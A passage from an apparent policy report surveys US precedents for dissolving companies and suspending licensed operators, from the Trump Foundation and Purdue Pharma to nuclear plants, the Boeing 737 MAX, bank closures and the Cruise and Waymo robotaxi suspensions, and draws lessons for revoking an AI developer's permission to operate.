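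The cancellation order lasted less than five months, and the appeals court suspended it for most of that time. If a judge ordered an AI lab to dissolve without a plan for its customers and assets, the lab would probably ask for a similar stay. It would have a good chance of getting one, since an appeal is of little use to a company that has already been broken up.

### Nonprofits that agreed to close

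Dissolution has gone more smoothly where the organisation did not fight it. In 1998, New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, moved to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, which sponsored research, and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied. Cigarette makers funded both nonprofits, and Vacco alleged that the two had served as fronts for the industry and misled the public about smoking.

The council agreed to close that year. In November the largest cigarette makers signed a settlement with 46 states that required both bodies to shut down, and many of their internal documents became public. The cigarette makers kept their charters and kept selling cigarettes. The settlement allowed them to form new trade associations, subject to restrictions.

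The Donald J. Trump Foundation also closed by agreement. Barbara Underwood, then New York's attorney general, sued it in June 2018, alleging that Trump had used the charity's money to settle his businesses' legal disputes and to help his 2016 presidential campaign. The foundation agreed in December to dissolve under court supervision. In November 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million for misusing the foundation. Eight charities received that money and the roughly $1.8 million left in the foundation.

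Neither closure helps much in predicting how an AI lab would respond. The foundation had no employees, and the cigarette makers gave up two organizations that had become a liability, whereas a lab's owners would be giving up the business itself.

### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, was a much larger business than Northern Leasing. It closed under a bankruptcy plan, and no court dissolved it at a state's request. It was also a limited partnership, so it had no corporate charter for a state to revoke.

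Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over its role in the opioid epidemic. It has pleaded guilty twice to federal charges over its marketing of OxyContin, according to 1stOncology's *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor*. An affiliated company entered the first guilty plea in 2007, and the business survived for almost two decades after that conviction.

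The US Supreme Court rejected Purdue Pharma's earlier bankruptcy plan in 2024 because it protected the company's owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. More than 99% of voting creditors supported a revised version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. A judge confirmed it on 18 November 2025. It took effect on 1 May 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of Plan Effectiveness* (2026).

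Purdue Pharma's chapter 11 plan transferred substantially all of the company's operating assets to a new company, Knoa Pharma, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's lawyers at Davis Polk. An independent nonprofit owns Knoa, which will develop and distribute treatments for addiction and overdose. The Sacklers are paying up to $7 billion, most of it to trusts for public and private creditors, and individual victims will share up to $865 million. The settlement also bars the family from the US opioid business, the Hartford Business Journal reports.

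Purdue's creditors had a say in who would own the business next and what its purpose would be. A similar agreement could place a failed lab's model weights with an owner that regulators trusted. But the Purdue agreement took more than six years to reach, and Purdue accepted it only after the damage had led to more legal claims than the company could pay.

### The Unocal petition

In most of the cases so far, the attorney general wanted to act. In September 1998 a coalition of about 30 groups and individuals asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to seek to dissolve the Union Oil Company of California, known as Unocal. Daily Journal's *Groups Want AG to Dissolve Unocal Over Alleged Abuses* (1998) described Unocal as one of the nation's largest oil companies.

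The 127-page petition accused Unocal of decades of environmental destruction, hundreds of violations of workplace safety law and complicity in human rights abuses abroad, including forced labour on a pipeline in Burma. Lungren's office quickly declined to sue. Its letter was four sentences long and gave no reasons, according to Robert Benson, the law professor who led the campaign. Benson gave this account in a letter that edmays (1999) reposted to an online mailing list in a message titled *Burma Out!! The Morgan Guaranty & Trust connection*.

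Lungren's office offered to let the petitioners sue in the state's name. They refused because they considered the suit the attorney general's responsibility and could not afford to fight Unocal themselves. In April 1999 they resubmitted the petition to Lungren's successor, Bill Lockyer.

Benson argued that the law gave Lockyer little choice. California's Code of Civil Procedure says the attorney general "must bring the action, whenever he has reason to believe" that a company has unlawfully exercised corporate power. But the attorney general still decides whether there is reason to believe it. Benson thought a court could have overruled Lungren for abusing his discretion, but the coalition refiled the petition instead, so no judge ruled on Benson's view.

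Lockyer refused too. CorpWatch's *US: CA Attorney General Refuses to Revoke Unocal's Charter* describes him debating protesters on a Los Angeles pavement. He told them his office could not investigate human rights abuses in other countries and that he had no client in the matter. He later acknowledged to law students that he had the power to seek revocation and might consider using it in another case.

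An attorney general could make a similar argument about capacity in a case against an AI lab, since few state offices have staff who can examine a frontier model. Groups that have asked officials to dissolve OpenAI depend on the same discretion. A petition may still have some effect if the official refuses it. Benson's coalition noted that Unocal ended its dealings with the Taliban after the first petition, and said the press had partly credited the petition.

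According to Benson's letter, an earlier California attorney general, Evelle Younger, used this power against a private water company accused of supplying contaminated water. That public health dispute, which reached an appeals court in 1976, is closer to a suit over a dangerous AI model than the fraud cases are.

### Which targets closed, and when the harm came

| Target | Type of organisation | Outcome | Time taken |
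|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco Institute and Council for Tobacco Research | Industry-funded nonprofits | Closed by agreement | Less than a year to agree |
| Unocal | Large operating company | Two attorneys general refused to sue | No suit |
| Northern Leasing | Operating company | Court ordered dissolution | Four years, plus an appeal |
| Trump Foundation | Charity with no employees | Dissolved by agreement | Six months to agree |
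| NRA | Membership nonprofit | Court refused dissolution | Nineteen months |
| Trump Organization | Group of operating companies | Judge withdrew the cancellation order | Seventeen months |
| Purdue Pharma | Large operating company | Closed through bankruptcy | More than six years |

Northern Leasing is the only organisation in the table that a court ordered to dissolve over its objection. It was an operating company, but its customers were mostly better off without it. No court in these cases forced a large business to close when its customers wanted it to continue, as a judge would have to do to dissolve a leading AI lab.

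The alleged harm also came first in every case. New York sued Northern Leasing about six years after the earliest conduct in the case, and Purdue's bankruptcy came twelve years after the first guilty plea. Even in the NRA case, where the judge found insufficient public harm, the money was already gone. None of these attorneys general had to use the part of the 1890 test that covers threatened harm. A state that tried to dissolve an AI lab before the lab's models had hurt anyone would have to rely on the trust cases.

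## How often companies lose their charters, and what rarity can predict

US states dissolve a great many companies every year, nearly always because they stopped paying taxes or filing reports. States almost never dissolve a company because it harmed the public. Nobody seems to keep a national count of such cases, but the partial counts are all very low. For example, reported cases under New York's main anti-fraud law closed about a dozen businesses in almost seventy years.

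The rarity of charter revocations is only weak evidence that a government would almost never revoke an AI developer's right to operate. Several explanations of that rarity fit the counts, and some might not apply to a new AI law.

### Charters lost over paperwork

There also seems to be no national count of administrative dissolutions, and one would be hard to compile because states define the event differently. When the National Association of Secretaries of State surveyed the officials who keep company registers (NASS, 2014), California's said the state "suspends" or "forfeits" a company's powers over missed filings and uses "dissolution" only for a permanent end. Connecticut could at the time dissolve a company only for failing to keep an agent to receive legal papers. Delaware lets a company be reinstated at any time, while Rhode Island allows ten years, after which the company must go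 to the legislature or a court.

Delaware had 2,157,482 business entities in 2024 and 2,287,728 in 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Since the state registered 334,461 new ones in 2025, about 204,000 must have left the register. The same subtraction for corporations alone gives about 51,000. These totals include mergers and voluntary closures as well as voided charters, and they are reduced by the number of companies that revived old charters.

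Other states publish the number of companies at risk. The West Virginia Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Warner offers advice to WV business owners* (2025) reports that about 50,000 of the state's 155,000 reporting businesses missed the June 2025 filing deadline, and calls that number normal. In Nebraska, 29,537 companies and nonprofits faced dissolution two weeks before the state's deadline that month (Osmond Republican's *Second filing deadline approaching* (2025)). Many of these businesses presumably filed late and survived.

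A few administrative cases involve serious misconduct. *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* (Noonan, 2012) describes stock brokerages that had defrauded investors of $81 million. Florida revoked their charters in the 1990s, but on filing technicalities, so a count of only dissolutions for public harm would miss them. Noonan also points out that mostly small companies lose their charters this way, since large ones employ lawyers who file the paperwork on time.

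### Dissolutions for harm to the public

All fifty states have laws that let officials seek to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers, but Noonan found that officials "virtually never" use them. He searched a legal database for cases citing § 284, Delaware's revocation statute, and found no sign that the state had used it since it sued clubs and associations in the 1950s.

Delaware has since used a parallel power against a business. According to Open Casebook, the Court of Chancery in 2018 cancelled the certificates of the companies behind Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. A search for § 284 cases would miss this one because the companies were limited liability companies, which come under a different statute.

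The federal government has a rough equivalent of charter revocation. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, a court can fine an organisation all its net assets if it operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means. Noonan found only a few reported uses, all against minor organisations.

The most systematic count covers New York's Executive Law § 63(12), which the state used against Northern Leasing and the Trump Organization. Condon (2024), in *If Trump's real estate empire is 'dissolved' under New York anti-fraud law*, reported an Associated Press review of nearly 150 cases since the law passed in 1956. The review, which involved weeks of searching two legal databases, found a dozen cases in which a court had ordered a business closed.

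In nearly all of these cases, identifiable people had lost money or received worthless goods or services. The closed businesses included a private equity firm that stole millions of dollars from thousands of investors and a breast cancer charity that spent almost all of its $9 million in donations on salaries, perks and other expenses. Judges usually acted as a last resort, to stop an ongoing fraud.

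The one exception was a small company that wrote term papers for college students and was closed in 1972. The attorney general argued that the victim was "the integrity of the educational process". An attorney general who wanted to close an AI developer over a diffuse harm to society could cite that case, but it is old, and few people would have missed the company.

A company could stay open even after people had been hurt or lost money. In 2011 a judge refused to shut down a river rafting company after a customer had drowned, even though the state showed that the company repeatedly used unlicensed guides or none at all. The judge instead told the owner to post a $50,000 bond and fix the problems. The same family still ran the business, under another name, when Condon wrote. This is probably the case in the review most like a suit over an unsafe AI model, because it involved a death and repeated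 safety violations.

A dozen of about 150 reported suits ended in closure, a rate of roughly 8%. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a dangerous company will close. Many of the suits may never have sought closure. Condon also warns that the databases omit some cases that the parties settled or the state dropped. Counting settlements in which a business agreed to close would raise the rate, and counting dropped cases would lower it.

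### Arthur Andersen and the companies that survived conviction

Criminal convictions offer a larger sample. A conviction doesn't revoke a company's charter, but many lawyers believe it can still destroy the company. They usually cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron.

After Enron collapsed in 2001, federal prosecutors investigated Andersen for destroying Enron documents. When plea talks failed, they charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice (Brickey 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). A jury convicted it in June 2002, and by August it had closed its US business, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

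Corporate defence lawyers concluded that the government should rarely charge a company with a crime, because thousands of innocent employees may lose their jobs. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* credits these lawyers with changing how prosecutors treat companies. Prosecutors came to rely on deferred prosecution agreements, under which they file charges but drop them if the company meets certain conditions.

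Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested whether convictions destroy companies. He used law professor Brandon Garrett's database of corporate convictions to examine publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found that none had failed because of its conviction.

A draft of Markoff's article covered 51 convicted companies, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, though the published count may differ. Thirty-six were still trading on the same stock exchange and had neither merged nor changed their names. Another 11 had merged or been bought in circumstances that did not suggest failure. Markoff thought the other four could reasonably be called business failures, but he concluded that their convictions had not caused them to fail.

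Markoff accepted that a conviction could be fatal, but he thought the danger depended on whether it threatened the company's core business. Andersen's did, because the Securities and Exchange Commission bars convicted felons from practising before it, so Andersen could not have continued auditing public companies. On this account, the conviction was so dangerous because it meant losing an authorisation to operate. A licensing law would expose AI developers to the same risk.

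Markoff's sample probably also overrepresents companies that were likely to survive. Prosecutors who feared another Andersen could offer deferred or non-prosecution agreements to companies they considered fragile and convict the sturdier ones. The Justice Department made 535 such agreements from 1992 to mid-2019, according to Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*. Markoff's study also leaves out private companies and partnerships, including Andersen. Publicly traded companies were probably a small minority of those convicted, since the University of Virginia reported that Garrett's database at one point listed 2,163 corporate convictions and guilty pleas since 2000.

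### What no failures in 51 cases can show

Even if we set aside these problems, companies could still face some risk when none in the sample failed. Suppose that every convicted company has the same chance, *p*, of failing because of its conviction, and that one company's fate doesn't affect another's. The chance of seeing no failures among *n* companies is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large.

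For the draft's 51 companies, the upper bound is roughly 3/51, or 5.9%, and the exact calculation gives 5.7%. Markoff's result is compatible with a risk as high as about one in 17. It also depends on his judgement that no conviction caused any of the four companies to fail. If a conviction did cause one of those failures, the upper bound rises to about 9%.

Markoff measured how often companies fail after a conviction that leaves them free to continue, whereas an order revoking permission to train or deploy models would stop the business directly. The 5.9% is therefore not an upper limit on the chance that a developer would lose its right to operate for breaking a new AI statute. How often officials issued such orders would depend on what the statute required them to prove, who made the decision and what other penalties they could impose.

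The calculation also requires past cases, which a new statute doesn't have. Suppose that after some years ten developers had broken the law and none had lost its permission. The exact upper bound on the rate of withdrawal would still be about 26%, and with five developers it would be 45%. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a useful record could take decades to build. The cases wouldn't be independent either, since the same official might decide most of them, and a new administration could suddenly change the rate.

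### Why officials rarely use the sanction

To predict anything about a new law, we need to know why revocation has been rare under the old ones. At least five explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for AI.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Implication for an AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| The legal test is strict | Attorneys general sue fairly often and lose | An easier test would produce more revocations |
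| Enforcers are reluctant | Few suits, even where the facts are strong | An easier test would change little by itself |
| Officials fear for employees and customers | Small or fraudulent companies close, and large useful ones survive | The leading developers would be hard to close |
| Companies settle under threat | Large concessions soon after an official threatens to sue | The power could matter even if nobody used it |
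| The threat deters misconduct | Little serious misconduct where revocation is a real risk | Rare use could be a sign of success |

The strict test affects the outcome of some cases. It defeated New York's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association. In 1912 Tennessee's highest court reversed a ruling that had revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter for playing on Sundays, because it considered the offence too minor (Open Casebook). But a strict test should produce failed suits, and Noonan found hardly any suits in Delaware. Attorneys general may choose not to sue because they expect to lose. Their internal memos on cases they declined would show whether that was the reason.

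Noonan thinks state attorneys general have little incentive to sue. A company's misconduct usually hurts people in other states, while the company pays taxes and employs lobbyists in its home state. It can also reincorporate in a friendlier state. Delaware has the most to lose, since its Division of Corporations brought in $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. One could test this by checking whether attorneys general sue more often in states that earn little from chartering companies.

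Legislators have been reluctant too. In 1994 Kentucky's Senate passed a bill that would have automatically revoked a company's charter to do business in the state if its employees were convicted of bribing public officials. In 2003 a California senator proposed barring companies with repeated convictions from operating in the state. Neither bill became law.

The New York cases suggest that the strict public-harm threshold is not the main obstacle to dissolution, and that concern about side effects also matters. Closures were rare even under § 63(12), which doesn't require the state to meet that threshold or to show that anyone lost money. Judges tended to close only businesses whose customers were better off without them. In 2001 a judge declined to appoint a receiver for a pornography site that had made millions of dollars of illegal credit card charges, calling receivership an "extraordinary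 remedy".

Settlements are harder to assess because they often leave no public record. The tobacco industry's two nonprofits and the Trump Foundation all agreed to close after New York took legal action. But companies that sign deferred prosecution agreements are mostly trying to avoid a conviction, so those agreements are weak evidence about the threat of losing a charter. Letters between attorneys general and companies would be better evidence, especially if a company had resisted every demand until the attorney general mentioned dissolution.

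Deterrence is the least convincing of the five. An older study that Noonan cites found that the federal government started enforcement actions against more than 60% of the 580 largest US corporations in 1975 or 1976. Public Citizen identified 38 corporate repeat offenders, 36 of them major corporations. Companies might have behaved even worse without the threat of losing their charters, but a large Delaware company has had little reason to fear a penalty that the state appears never to have used against a company like it.

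On this evidence, reluctant enforcers and fear of side effects probably explain why charters are rarely revoked better than the legal test does. If so, a legislature that only loosened the legal test for revoking an AI developer's permission to operate shouldn't expect many revocations. It would also have to choose an enforcer with reasons to act, and plan for the customers and employees who depend on the developer.

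### The case for using it more

Supporters of charter revocation argue that fines don't work on large companies. If a company expects to gain $100 million from a crime and has a 10% chance of conviction, the crime is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $1 billion. A company with only $500 million in assets can't pay that. Actual fines are usually far smaller. According to Noonan, the median federal fine for a convicted organisation in 2009 was $119,000.

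Noonan's main example is BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005, and investigators blamed safety failures that extended to the company's board. In 2006, BP's corroded pipelines spilled oil twice in Alaska. By the time the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, BP had already agreed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in penalties and restitution for various offences. He wanted Congress to let federal courts revoke the charters of companies repeatedly convicted of serious crimes, which would also stop a state from protecting its own corporations.

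Mary Kreiner Ramirez made a similar proposal in 2005 in *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Her Corporate Death Penalty Act would apply a "three strikes" rule to companies that reoffend. She expected it to apply rarely. The article's abstract describes a trustee who would protect innocent shareholders and employees from the harm dissolution would cause. She and Steven Ramirez returned to the idea in their 2017 book *The Case for the Corporate Death Penalty*, which focuses on Wall Street.

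Coffee (2022), a Columbia law professor, agrees in *Crime and the Corporation* that fines deter poorly, since even record penalties seldom move a company's share price. But he rejects the Ramirezes' remedy because he thinks it would punish "the innocent (and powerless)" far more than any sanction in use today. He would instead penalize senior managers, who are best placed to prevent the crime and, in his view, the least deterred at present.

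Coffee's objection is strongest where employees and customers would bear the loss. A trustee who kept the business running could spare many of them, but would also preserve whatever made the business dangerous, which for an AI developer might be the models themselves. Revocation doesn't fully solve the problem with fines either, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, whether a court fines the company into insolvency or dissolves it. Any extra deterrence would have to come mostly from managers' fear of losing their jobs and control of the company.

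A three-strikes rule is also a poor fit for a legislature worried about a single AI catastrophe, because it takes effect only after a third conviction. It better suits companies that cause a series of separate harms, as BP did.

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, regulators try to persuade companies to comply. If that fails, they move up to warnings, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only weapon is revocation can hardly ever use it, because the penalty is out of proportion to most offences, and that companies know this and ignore the threat. When the regulator has smaller penalties and uses them, a company can see that continued defiance will bring it closer to revocation.

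Revocation would be rare if the enforcement pyramid worked well, because most companies would comply before they reached the top, but also if it had broken down, because officials would never go that far. How officials treat companies that keep breaking the law after a smaller penalty can show which is the case. While BP was on criminal probation over the Texas City explosion, it failed to make safety upgrades that the government had required, and prosecutors decided not to revoke its probation.

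## How regulators suspend operators in licensed industries

US regulators have stopped nuclear reactors, airliners, banks and driverless cars within days of learning of a danger, sometimes before anyone was hurt. Most of the contested dissolution suits took years, and few ended in closure. A law requiring AI developers to hold an operating authorisation would have more in common with the licensing rules for those industries than with corporate law.

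Famous suspensions are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often regulators learn of a danger and do nothing. But comparing them does suggest which kinds of power officials are willing to use.

### A nuclear plant closed over sleeping operators

Running a commercial reactor in the US requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can order a plant to stop immediately, before any hearing, if public health or safety requires it.

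On 24 March 1987 the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling. An internal NRC memo largely credits this speed to one investigator, who spent the weekend interviewing people and established that there was an immediate safety concern.

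The NRC based the order on the company's record, although there had been no accident. It said in the order, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, that managers knew or should have known that their operators were not following the rules, and had failed to correct them. The NRC therefore wrote that it "lacks reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

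That trigger is much easier to meet than the public-harm threshold. The NRC had to prove only that it no longer had good grounds for confidence, not that an accident was likely.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months before the tip, even though the NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. But because the NRC could question the staff, it checked the allegation in a week. An agency that received a similar tip about an AI lab, and had no right to question employees or see records, would have to act on an unverified tip or wait.

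The NRC issued Philadelphia Electric eight notices of violation and $485,000 in civil penalties at Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, according to *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a review by Congress's audit office. The NRC had thus used smaller penalties first, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid recommends. In 1988 it proposed further fines of $1.25 million for the company and $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators. It had never fined individual operators before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

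The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let it reopen, and their chairman warned the company that "we will be watching you very closely" (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). During the shutdown, the company found that its repair backlog was larger than the NRC had known when it ordered the backlog reduced. The title of the audit office's report suggests that the NRC had no settled criteria for deciding when a plant was ready to restart. A suspended AI developer could face the same uncertainty, and might find it harder to survive two years without its main product than a utility with other power stations.

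### Two groundings of the Boeing 737

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep aircraft on the ground in several ways. It can issue an emergency order if its head believes a safety emergency requires immediate action. It can issue an airworthiness directive if it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions for handling the problem, but it let the planes keep flying. That December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

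On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union did so on 12 March, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA issued its own emergency order on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the site that linked the crash to an earlier one. It lifted the order 20 months later, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had approved new pilot training.

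The FAA moved much faster in January 2024. A panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, another version of the MAX, minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The plane landed safely with only minor injuries, and the next day the FAA grounded about 171 planes with the same type of panel. It approved an inspection procedure within three weeks, and airlines began returning the planes to service.

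The FAA may have become more cautious after the criticism it received in 2019, but the second decision was also easier. The hole in the fuselage was obvious, an inspection could show whether another plane had the same fault, and the grounding was likely to be short. In 2018 the danger came from how software, a sensor and pilots interacted, and Boeing would need months to fix it. Failures of AI models will probably resemble the 2018 problem more closely.

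Measuring a danger doesn't by itself lead a regulator to stop it. In December 2018, the FAA had an estimate of deaths that could have justified a grounding, but no rule required it to act when such an estimate passed a given level. Officials judged that the new pilot instructions would be enough until Boeing fixed the software.

### A diabetes drug and the meaning of "imminent"

A drug company needs federal approval to sell a new medicine. Withdrawing that approval normally involves notice and a chance for a hearing, which can take more than a year. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately by finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the manufacturer then gets an expedited hearing. The secretary must make this finding personally and can't delegate it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

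Joseph Califano used the power in July 1977 to suspend phenformin, a drug that lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, had petitioned for the suspension in April, and the FDA had started the ordinary withdrawal process in May. Califano gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments, so general sales ended in October. The ordinary process finished about a year later, in November 1978.

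Some doctors and patients sued to keep the drug available. In *Forsham v. Califano* (1977), a federal judge declined to block the order and accepted the five considerations that Califano had used:

- how severe the harm could be while the ordinary process ran;
- how likely that harm was during the same period;
- what risk patients would face if they lost the drug suddenly;
- how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal anyway; and
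- whether there were other ways to protect the public.

The judge accepted Califano's reading of "imminent hazard" rather than the plaintiffs' view that it should mean a sudden crisis. Under Califano's reading, a hazard can be imminent even if it has existed for years, so long as people are likely to suffer serious harm before an ordinary hearing could end. More dangers therefore qualify for the emergency procedure when the ordinary one is slower.

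Patients taking phenformin had already died, so the case is no evidence that the secretary would act on a prediction alone. It also appears to be the only time a secretary has suspended approval of a human drug in this way. Such suspensions are probably rare partly because manufacturers usually withdraw a drug themselves when the FDA presses them. Another reason may be that the decision belongs to a politician who runs a large department, whereas the FAA and NRC orders came from specialist agencies. If a bill gave a cabinet secretary emergency power over AI, that power might also be rarely used.

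### Closing banks by formula

Banking has the most mechanical trigger of these industries. Under a system called prompt corrective action, a bank's capital ratios determine what regulators must do to it. Capital is roughly the value of a bank's assets minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors do.

Congress created the system in 1991 to leave reluctant regulators less room to delay. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators had let hundreds of insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many lost even more money.

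Regulators use several ratios, some of which give more weight to riskier assets. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its total assets. The process runs as follows:

1. Every quarter the bank reports its finances, and examiners inspect it on site at least every 12 to 18 months.
2. If the leverage ratio falls below 4%, the bank is "undercapitalized". It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it needs approval to open branches or buy other companies.
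3. Below 3%, it is "significantly undercapitalized". The regulator must take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell new shares or replace its managers.
4. If tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, falls to 2% of assets or less, the bank is "critically undercapitalized". The regulator then has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless it records why some other action would work better.
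5. The regulator can renew that exception, but not indefinitely. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized after roughly a year, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless it certifies that the bank is viable and meets several financial conditions.

Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets and $50 million in capital, and its core capital equals its tangible equity. A loss of $12 million lowers its capital ratio from 5% to about 3.8%, so it has to write a plan. Losing another $10 million lowers the ratio to 2.9%, and the regulator must intervene more forcefully. A further loss of $9 million leaves $19 million of capital and $969 million of assets, a ratio just under 2%. The 90 days then begin, although the bank still owns more than it owes.

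Regulators closed nearly 500 banks between 2008 and 2013, compared with about a dozen businesses in the Associated Press review of New York's anti-fraud cases. Most of those banks were failing regardless of what regulators did, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the bank closures show that officials can routinely close companies when the law requires it.

The capital formula often triggered action too late. Congress's audit office concluded in 2011 that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the federal deposit insurance fund. Capital tends to fall only after a bank has made bad loans and begun to report the losses, and examiners had often spotted the problems earlier by other means. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized when its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. California's bank regulator closed it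 the next day using a different legal power. Regulators who relied on a single number for AI, such as the computing power used in training, could likewise miss whatever made a model dangerous.

Closing a bank is permanent, but the disruption to customers is usually limited. The federal government insures deposits up to $250,000, and it usually arranges for another bank to take over the accounts, often over a weekend, so customers can use the same branches on Monday. The owners generally lose their investment, but regulators don't have to weigh the bank's failings against millions of people losing access to their money.

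### Revoking a bank's charter after a conviction

The same regulators have a power that looks much more like judicial dissolution. Since 1992, if a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters these banks, must notify the bank that it intends to end the charter and must schedule a hearing. The OCC then considers how much senior managers knew, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether the local community would lose banking services it needs.

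No national bank appears to have lost its charter this way. The law requires a hearing only after a conviction, and prosecutors can resolve a case without convicting the bank. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that its US business had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution, partly because officials worried that a conviction would harm the financial system.

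In October 2024, TD Bank's main US subsidiary pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering. It apparently pleaded under the general conspiracy statute, and a conviction under that statute does not oblige the OCC to start proceedings to terminate a bank's charter. The bank kept its charter, but it and its affiliates agreed to pay about $3 billion, and the OCC capped the size of its US retail banking business.

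A severe mandatory penalty can change which charge a prosecutor brings. If AI developers automatically lost their permission to operate when convicted, fewer might be convicted. Prompt corrective action is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on a prosecutor's decision. A bank could lie about its capital, but examiners check its books.

### Driverless cars in California

The closest precedent for suspending an AI system comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits companies need to run driverless cars on the state's public roads. The DMV's current *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most applicants to test their cars for 50,000 miles and present a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the cars are safe. Permit holders then send the DMV crash reports and quarterly data on mileage and breakdowns.

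On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over the pedestrian. It stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise met the California DMV the day after the accident and showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again, and the DMV learned this from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, 22 days after the accident.

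The order gave two grounds for suspension, that Cruise's cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The second is much easier to establish, because officials could compare the two videos without predicting how the cars would behave. Regulators of AI labs will also depend on what the labs tell them. If misleading the regulator were a ground for suspension, they could have a case for suspending a lab before they fully understood its model.

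Before suspending Cruise's driverless vehicles, the California DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated two other crashes, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the suspension still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver behind the wheel, and that there was "no set time" for it to end.

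Cruise never got its driverless permits back. It stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, its chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was legally reversible but became permanent in practice, although the company's lack of candour and heavy losses also contributed. An AI lab that lost its customers to competitors during a suspension might not recover either.

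On 11 November 2026 the California DMV issued a narrower order against Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November three of the company's cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

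Waymo said that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the cars nevertheless posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had led to earlier restrictions and a recall. The failure had recurred after Waymo tried to fix it, so the department did not have to guess whether it could happen again.

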